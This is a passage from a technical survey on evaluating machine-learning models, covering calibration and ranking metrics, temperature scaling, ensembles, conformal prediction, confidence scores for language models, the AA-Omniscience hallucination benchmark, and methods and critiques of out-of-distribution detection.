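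Active testing tries to get more from each label by choosing which inputs to label. It relies on a second model, the surrogate, to predict which labels would be most informative, and the computation this required had made the method impractical for large models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that the surrogate can be a smaller language model that learns from a few examples in its prompt and needs no updating as labels come in. They could also choose inputs well without first running the evaluated model on them, and their estimates used fewer labels than standard practice and were more accurate. They also provide a way to estimate the remaining error from a single run.

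## Estimating confidence in each output

A user deciding which individual outputs to act on needs a confidence score for each one, because an accuracy estimate does not distinguish between them. Confidence scores can be good in two different ways. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) illustrates this with two invented models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

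Model A assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.95, and 95% of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But an investor can't use a confidence that never varies to avoid the 5% that are wrong. Model B is badly calibrated, because its predictions with confidence 0.6 are always right and those with confidence 0.4 are always wrong. It still ranks every right prediction above every wrong one, so an investor who follows only the predictions at 0.6 never acts on a wrong one.

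Calibration matters when someone uses the confidence as a probability, for example to weigh the risk of an operation against the chance that a patient is ill. Ranking is enough for deciding which outputs to accept and which to check. Halving every confidence makes a good score poorly calibrated but doesn't change its ranking, and developers can restore the calibration by rescaling the score with some labelled examples. Rescaling can't help Model A, because its confidence contains no information about which predictions are wrong.

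### Metrics for calibration and ranking

Suppose a classifier produces the five outputs below, sorted by confidence. In each row, the last two columns assume that a user accepts that output and all those above it. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 20% | 0% |
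| 0.90 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | no | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | no | 100% | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. It sorts the n outputs into bins of equal width by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where the sum runs over the bins b and n_b is the number of outputs in a bin. With five bins, each including its upper end, the top two outputs share a bin with an average confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 1. The next two share a bin with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.5, and the last has a bin to itself. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.25. With only two bins, all five outputs land in the upper one and the ECE drops to 0.19. Two ECE values are therefore comparable only if the bins are the same, and each bin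 needs far more outputs than this for its accuracy to mean anything.

The Brier score needs no bins. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In this example, it is (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.80² + 0.30² + 0.60²) / 5, or about 0.22. The original version adds up the squared differences for every class, not just the predicted one.

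The Brier score is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest only when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. Zhu and colleagues divide the loss under any strictly proper score into three parts. Calibration loss is the mismatch that ECE is meant to measure. Grouping loss arises when inputs with different chances of being right receive the same confidence. Irreducible loss remains because the right label is sometimes uncertain even with full knowledge of the input.

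A classifier can have grouping loss even when its ECE is 0. For example, if a classifier gives 100 inputs a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 of them right, its ECE is 0. But its answer may be certain to be right on 50 of those inputs and have only a 60% chance of being right on the other 50, because their labels are uncertain. The Brier score is then 0.16, of which 0.04 is grouping loss and 0.12 is irreducible. Giving the first 50 inputs a confidence of 1.0 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.6 would remove the grouping loss and raise the failure AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81, while the ECE would stay at 0.

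In the table of five outputs, the right output has higher confidence than the wrong one in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the failure AUROC is 0.83. The table also gives the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. The area under that curve, the AURC, is the average of the five risks, (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5 = 0.20. If the third and fourth outputs swapped places, the risk at 60% coverage would be zero and the AURC would fall to 0.13, the lowest possible value for a classifier with two errors in five outputs.

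AURC therefore depends on both how many errors there are and how well the score ranks them. The following results for the two stock-market models, calculated using the definitions above and a long series of predictions, show how much this can matter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.16 |
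| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the failure AUROC favours Model B, the model that allows error-free investing. Galil and colleagues conclude that no single metric suits every use, and that users who know the accuracy they need should compare models by their coverage at that accuracy. In their comparison of two real image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But no threshold raised its accuracy on accepted images above 95%, because too many of its most confident outputs were wrong. ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

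A variant, E-AURC, is the model's AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at its accuracy. It is 0.07 in the five-output example and zero for Model B. E-AURC is meant to measure only the quality of the ranking, but Galil and colleagues found that it still varies with accuracy.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence in MSP is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

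pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Developers choose the T that minimises the log-loss (the average of −log p for the true class) on labelled validation examples. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them further apart. The largest logit remains the largest, so the classifier's outputs and accuracy don't change. In the cat-or-dog example, a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence for the clear cat from 0.95 to 0.82 and for the airplane from 0.96 to 0.83, which would still be the highest of the five photographs.

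Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by MSP when there are three or more classes. With two classes the ranking is fixed, because MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits. Suppose one photograph has logits 1.5, 0 and −10, and another has 2.4, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.82 and 0.85 at a temperature of 1, but 0.68 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2. The second photograph's confidence falls further because two other classes gain substantial probability as the temperature rises, rather than one.

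How much this affects ranking in practice seems to depend on the network. Zhu and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling fitted on validation data slightly lowered the failure AUROC in all six cases, with the largest drop from 0.929 to 0.911. Even fitting the temperature on the test set raised the AUROC by no more than 0.003. Some other calibration methods, which change how the network trains, harmed the ranking more.

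Galil and colleagues, by contrast, found that temperature scaling usually improved the ranking when applied to pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, meaning that they had been underconfident. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, which gives temperature scaling more scope to reorder the inputs. Temperature scaling made the ECE worse for some networks, which can happen because the fitted temperature minimises the log-loss, not the ECE.

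Their survey covered 484 of these classifiers. Overall, better calibration went with better ranking, but only moderately, with a rank correlation of −0.5 between ECE and failure AUROC. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 networks of the ResNet family, but +0.76 among 28 networks of the XCiT family, where networks that ranked better tended to be worse calibrated. A developer who picks a network for its low ECE may therefore get a poor failure detector.

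Training method also made a large difference. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, improved both ECE and failure AUROC more than the other training methods in the survey. It helped even when the imitated network was much worse on both measures. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, ranked their outputs best. No other networks could reach 99% accuracy while accepting more than 30% of the ImageNet images.

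### Ensembles, dropout and two kinds of uncertainty

The probabilities from a single network do not show whether an equally good network would give different ones for the same input. To check this, developers can use a deep ensemble, in which they train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. When the networks favour different classes, the average is less confident than the individual predictions.

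Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single trained network. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't come to rely on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. It then treats the results as the predictions of an ensemble's members. But each prediction takes many runs, and how much the results vary depends on the share of units switched off.

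Both methods make it possible to split the uncertainty in two. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is too dark to show which animal is in it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, as when the training data contained few animals of that kind. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. For M members with probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄,

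H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, the mutual information I, is the epistemic part. I measures how far the members' probabilities differ from their average. The table applies the formula to two invented photographs and an ensemble of two networks, with entropy in bits.

| Photograph | Network 1 (cat, dog) | Network 2 (cat, dog) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
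|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in the dark | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rare breed | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The ensemble's average is 0.5 for each class for both the rare breed and the dark photograph, so MSP computed from the average cannot separate them. More training photographs would probably reduce the uncertainty about the rare breed, whereas the dark photograph calls for a better camera or a second picture. For deciding whether to trust the output, the total uncertainty matters more than its source, since the ensemble is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

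The formula computes both kinds of uncertainty from the networks' predictions, so both estimates can be wrong when the predictions are. If both networks give an airplane a 95% probability of being a cat, the epistemic part is zero and the total is only 0.29 bits, even though neither network was trained on airplanes. Overconfident networks also make the aleatoric part too small. Still, the networks in an ensemble often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so some OOD detectors use the epistemic part as their score.

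### Networks that learn to predict errors

Developers can also train a second, smaller network to predict whether the classifier's output is right, and use that prediction as the confidence score. They run the classifier on labelled examples, record which outputs are right, and train the second network on these results, with the classifier's features as input. The second network can pick up patterns that MSP misses, such as a breed that the classifier usually gets wrong despite high confidence.

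Finding enough errors to learn from is difficult. Zhu and colleagues point out that several such methods use the classifier's training examples, on which modern networks make few or no mistakes. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy on 50,000 training examples makes only 50 errors. It makes errors at a realistic rate on labelled examples kept out of training, but keeping them out leaves less data to train the classifier.

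Zhu and colleagues also describe methods that avoid the problem. One counts how often the classifier has labelled each example correctly so far in training, and adjusts the training so that examples with higher counts receive higher confidence. A network that finishes with no training errors still made some earlier, so the counts separate easy examples from hard ones. Another method, Trust Score, compares the classifier with a much simpler one that labels an input according to the closest training examples. Confidence is low when the two disagree.

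### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label with a confidence. The user chooses a tolerated error rate α, such as 10%, and the sets then contain the true label at least 90% of the time. An output counts as right if the true label is anywhere in the set. The most common version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
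2. For each of them, compute 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label.
3. Sort these values from low to high and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and an α of 10%, q is the 90th value. If q is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.35 for fox and 0.10 for dog gets the set {cat, fox}, and one with 0.92 for cat gets {cat}. If every label has a probability below 0.3, the set is empty.

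If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, its own value of 1 − p is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the true label is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor classifier gives the true label low probabilities, which raises q and makes the sets larger.

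The 90% guarantee holds on average, not for each input. Suppose 80% of the photographs are clear and 20% are blurred. If the sets contain the true label for 97.5% of the clear photographs and 60% of the blurred ones, they meet the guarantee exactly, since 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. Anyone who relied on the 90% for a blurred photograph would be badly misled. The guarantee is also an average over possible choices of the labelled examples. With 99 examples, the proportion of sets that contain the true label typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points for a particular choice.

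The guarantee does not hold when new inputs come from a different distribution than the calibration data. Given the airplane, a cat-or-dog classifier with q = 0.7 returns {cat}, a single-label set that looks confident but is wrong. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of inputs whose set contains the true label, whereas in work on rejecting outputs it means the share of inputs that the model answers.

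### Confidence in a language model's answer

For a language model, evaluators first have to decide what counts as a right answer. On a multiple-choice test, it is the correct letter, and the model's probabilities for the letters work much like a classifier's softmax outputs. In mathematics, it is usually the correct final result, regardless of the reasoning. For a short factual question, a person or a second language model judges whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. A long text may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so evaluators either judge the text as a whole or score each claim separately.

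How answers are graded affects the measured quality of a confidence score. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers, a model that is always right and fully confident gets an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 and looks overconfident.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. Developers therefore often use the average log-probability per token as the confidence score instead. To evaluate this score, they grade answers against reference answers and check whether right answers score higher than wrong ones.

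Even with this correction, the score measures how likely a particular wording is. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France would write "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It is Paris" with 0.3, "The capital is Paris" with 0.2 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, although the model would name the right city with probability 0.9.

**Agreement among sampled answers.** Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. The method samples several answers to the same question, uses a second model to put two answers in one group when each implies the other, and computes

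−Σ P(c) log₂ P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the answers in group c. In the Paris example, the entropy over the four wordings is 1.85 bits. Over the two meanings it is 0.47 bits, which reflects how little the model actually wavers about the city.

Semantic entropy is measured for a question rather than a single answer, so evaluators must also choose which answer to grade. They commonly generate one extra answer with little randomness, compare it with the reference, and test whether such answers are more often right when entropy is low. Entropy can be high without any mistakes if a question has many right answers. For example, a model that knows every French city would have high semantic entropy when asked to name any one of them.

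The opposite failure is more serious. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, and self-agreement was only a weak sign of correctness in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

**Stated confidence.** Users can also ask the model how sure it is, which requires only one answer and no access to probabilities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a standard prompt for HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 very hard questions, that asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. A second language model checks whether the answer matches the reference. The stated confidence can then be used in the same formulas as a softmax probability. But the benchmark's score is the share of correct answers, so stating confidence accurately does not improve a model's score.

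A stated confidence is text that the model generates, and training may have shaped it to sound appropriate. If a model writes "90%" after nearly every answer and is right 90% of the time, then, like Model A, it has an ECE close to zero and a failure AUROC close to 0.5.

**Probes on internal states.** A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal vector at some layer, often at the last token of the question or answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. It is the language-model version of the error-predicting networks above. Developers train it on questions whose answers they have already graded, so "right" means whatever the grader accepted. The probe adds almost no computation and may use information missing from the model's written output. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to outside users. A probe trained on history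 questions may fail on chemistry because it has learned to recognize right answers in only one kind of data.

### Knowledge and guessing in AA-Omniscience

A language model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this choice. It was built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and its first version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

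A grading model puts each response into one of four categories. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The response "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the test reports three measures:

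- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is thus the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are false. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Partial answers count only in the denominator, so a vague answer results in a lower rate than a precise wrong one.

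In the 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures mean that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Haiku therefore had a higher net score, roughly −6 compared with −10, even though it answered less than half as many questions correctly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining to answer any questions.

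The current version of AA-Omniscience, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Its scores are not comparable with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis removed many questions that had become too easy and added new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its sister model Gemini 4 Argon was less accurate but had a hallucination rate of 4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had a rate of 50%. Around the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

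The table compares four of these models. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones. The last column excludes partial answers.

| Model (effort setting) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | ≈ 2% | ≈ 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | ≈ 5% | ≈ 7% |
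| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈ 65% | 50% | 48 | ≈ 17% | ≈ 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | ≈ 69% | 46 | ≈ 22% | ≈ 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but for every 100 questions, Fable gives about 20 more right answers than Argon and about 20 more wrong ones. Which is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If a wrong answer did five times as much harm, Argon would score about 38 and Fable about −42. If wrong answers did no harm, Fable would score 68 and Argon 48.

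The pattern continued with the November releases. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and reports a hallucination rate of 59% for Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. If Astra got two thirds of the questions right, it would have answered about one question in five wrongly at that rate. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a lower rate of 50%, so a newer model doesn't necessarily guess less.

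A low hallucination rate does not show that a model is good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Each model determines when it answers, which gives only one point on its risk-coverage curve. Argon answers about half of the questions with a risk of 4%, and Fable answers about 90% with a risk of 24%. Fable might also reach 4% if it answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Finding out would require a confidence score for every answer, including the ones that Argon declined to give.

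## Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector ranks inputs by how likely they are to come from the training distribution, whereas a confidence score ranks a model's outputs by how likely they are to be right. Researchers can't observe the training distribution directly, so they build benchmarks by labeling one dataset in-distribution and another OOD, then test whether a detector's scores separate the two.

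*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a standard benchmark for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the training images of the ID dataset.
2. Run it on the ID test images and on images from other datasets whose classes are not among its possible answers.
3. Compute a score for every image, and from the scores the OOD AUROC or FPR95.

When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of the same larger collection, so differences in image quality are of little use for telling them apart. The far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which differ more from CIFAR-10 and are usually easier to detect. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide its OOD datasets by subject, so Zhang and colleagues group them by how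 well existing detectors do on them.

Suppose a test has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. The FPR95 threshold is set so that 950 of the ID images score above it. If 169 OOD images also score above it, the FPR95 is 16.9%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses this definition, but Zhang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. The two figures can differ widely for the same scores, but the AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

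Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the fraction of alarms that are correct does. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 16.9% catches 83 of them but wrongly flags 495 ID inputs, so only about one alarm in seven is correct.

### When an input counts as OOD

New classes are clearly OOD, but researchers differ on how to label covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is one of the classes. In a second version of their benchmark, they add corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet images to the ID side, so flagging a blurred dog as OOD is an error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* counts covariate-shifted images as OOD, which makes flagging the same photograph correct. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) calls an input OOD only if its true label is not among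 the training labels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats covariate shift and new classes as separate kinds of OOD input.

Even with a formal definition, researchers still have to choose what counts as OOD. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution OOD if some region contains almost all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Under this definition, a test set with the usual photographs but more night scenes is not OOD, because the training distribution could have produced every image in it. Heavily corrupted images would be OOD if the training source never produces anything like them. Yet the benchmark counts them as ID, so in practice whether an image is OOD depends on the list of classes.

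Even when out-of-distribution inputs are defined as new classes, the labels can be wrong. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the classes, found a valid ImageNet object in 962, and could not settle the remaining 980.

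The opposite mistake is to label a familiar class as OOD. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, much worse than guessing. The class labeled OOD was memos, but the model's training data included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the model without the memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

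### Scores computed from the logits

MSP depends only on the differences between a classifier's logits. The energy score also depends on their overall size. At a temperature of 1 it is

s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

An input with logits 10 and 7 and one with logits 2 and −1 both have an MSP of 0.95, but their energy scores are 10.05 and 2.05. The energy score therefore helps if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits. Among the five invented photographs, the clear cat has an energy score of 4.05, the airplane 3.64, the clear dog 3.08, the blurred dog 2.31 and the ambiguous animal 1.80. The airplane scores lower than one of the four animals, so the OOD AUROC rises from 0 to 0.25 if the blurred dog counts as ID.

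### Scores computed from the features

Feature-based scores measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's feature space. The Mahalanobis score treats the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. With h(x) for the features of x,

s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input two units from the nearest class mean has a squared distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second.

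The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. Developers store the features of the training examples, usually scaled to length 1, and compute

s(x) = −‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖,

where h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. If the cats in the training data form two separate groups, indoor and outdoor, their mean may lie in the empty space between the groups. An input at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but it is far from every neighbour. The price is that the detector needs a large store of features and has to search it for each input.

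### Generative models and outlier exposure

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs and needs no class labels. The detector uses the model's log-likelihood, s(x) = log p(x), as its score and flags inputs with low scores.

Outlier exposure changes how the classifier trains. Developers add a collection of outliers, images that belong to none of the classes, and train the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. The loss is

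L = E_ID[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), u)],

where CE is the cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers), u gives probability 1/K to each of the K classes, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The cat-or-dog classifier would learn to output 0.5 and 0.5 for photographs of, say, furniture. Developers hope that it will then also be unsure about airplanes, and they can use MSP as the score.

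### Benchmark results

The table gives AUROCs for OOD detection from OpenOOD v1.5. ASH sets the smaller feature values to zero and adjusts the rest before computing the energy score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
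| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.95 | 0.96 | – | – |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH had the best ImageNet results in the table and the worst CIFAR-10 results. Its performance also depends on the network. The ImageNet figures above are for a ResNet-50. On a Swin transformer, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.45 for ASH, which is worse than guessing, and 0.82 for MSP. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise finds that rankings of detectors built on vision-language models do not transfer.

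Outlier exposure clearly leads on CIFAR-10. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports that it nearly saturates the standard benchmarks, but that its advantage fades on larger ones. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.85 for near-OOD and 0.89 for far-OOD detection with outlier exposure, compared with 0.83 and 0.90 with plain maximum softmax probability (MSP).

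Newer classifiers have improved the results considerably. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The next table shows the best detector for each OOD dataset with EVA02-L, their most accurate classifier. They picked the best detector after seeing the test results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of the 655 images they confirmed as OOD.

| OOD dataset | FPR95 | OOD AUROC |
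|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k were originally mislabelled as ImageNet classes, so they closely resemble those classes. One of them shows a Denison barb, a fish, but was labelled as an electric ray. The lowest FPR95 for any of the eight classifiers on this dataset was 64.4%. For six of the classifiers, the best detector was a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales all features to the same length, although the Mahalanobis score did poorly in OpenOOD v1.5.

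### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve out-of-distribution detection. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the model is about which known label to assign, and feature-based scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. A user cannot determine from either quantity where the input came from. Training a classifier only to separate its own classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

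To demonstrate this for features, they trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on images of dogs. The features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks also apply to dogs, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. No other score based on those features could do well either, because they did not capture the difference between cats and dogs.

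Sometimes the features do contain the difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs, but the detector gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues used examples of the OOD images to choose the most useful feature directions for four ImageNet classifiers, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the useful directions varied between OOD datasets, and choosing them for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on images of textures and on iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD input will arrive cannot choose the directions this way.

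Logit-based scores fail when ID images are ambiguous and when OOD images produce high confidence. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor is ID, but it has several correct ImageNet labels, so a good classifier should be uncertain about it. When Li and colleagues compared only such multi-label images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. In an example of the second failure, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with confidences that matched those for real trucks. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for the other logit-based scores, including energy.

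They also tested several common remedies:

- **Combined scores.** Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped for some models and datasets but not consistently. If the features of ID and OOD inputs coincide, the logits do too.
- **An extra "other" class.** A network learned to separate keyboards and porcupines from a third class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
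- **Outlier exposure.** Training with outliers improved the detection of most new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images, which the classifier should still have labelled correctly.
- **Epistemic uncertainty.** With unlimited ID data, a model has nothing left to learn about its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes. OOD inputs still exist. In an experiment with three classes, detection became worse as the amount of training data grew.

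Generative models are limited in a different way because they estimate only p(x), the probability of x under the ID source. Whether x is OOD also depends on its probability under the OOD source. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID values from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model that fits the ID data best is also centred on 0, and its likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the ID data badly, but its likelihood falls steadily from left to right and gives an AUROC of 0.92, the highest possible for these two distributions.

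Likelihood also depends on details unrelated to the intended boundary. Suppose the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common. A model that captures the frequency of each breed assigns a typical dog one hundredth the likelihood of a typical cat, although both are equally ID. Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical instead of whether it is probable, but they then have to decide which property should be typical. For example, if each point consists of 1,000 independent standard normal values, the most probable point is all zeros. Its length of zero is very unusual, since most points have a length near 32, but its average value is ordinary.

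Li and colleagues conclude that developers should first decide whether a model should flag shifted inputs or handle them correctly. They call for flagging methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

### How well the argument holds up

The distinction between the quantities is sound, but a score that measures something other than an input's origin can still be useful if the two usually correlate. How strongly they correlate depends on what the network has learned. A network needs few features for three classes, but many for 1,000 classes or broad pretraining. In Li and colleagues' own results, the four logit-based scores failed to flag 77% to 82% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50, but only 45% to 56% with the largest DINOv2 model, which had been trained on a huge number of web images.

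The 18.8% for EVA02-L may partly reflect its pretraining rather than further progress. The images in ImageNet-OOD fall outside the 1,000 classes that EVA02-L was adapted to recognise, but they come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which it had already trained. Li and colleagues had earlier observed a sudden rise in AUROC for classifiers with this kind of pretraining.

Evidence from vision-language models supports the claim that detectors fail to use information that is present. These models measure how well an image matches a piece of text, so a user can list names for things outside the ID classes as well as for the classes themselves. With a(x, t) as the exponential of the scaled match between image x and name t, the score is

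s(x) = Σ_ID a(x, t) / (Σ_ID a(x, t) + Σ_outside a(x, t)).

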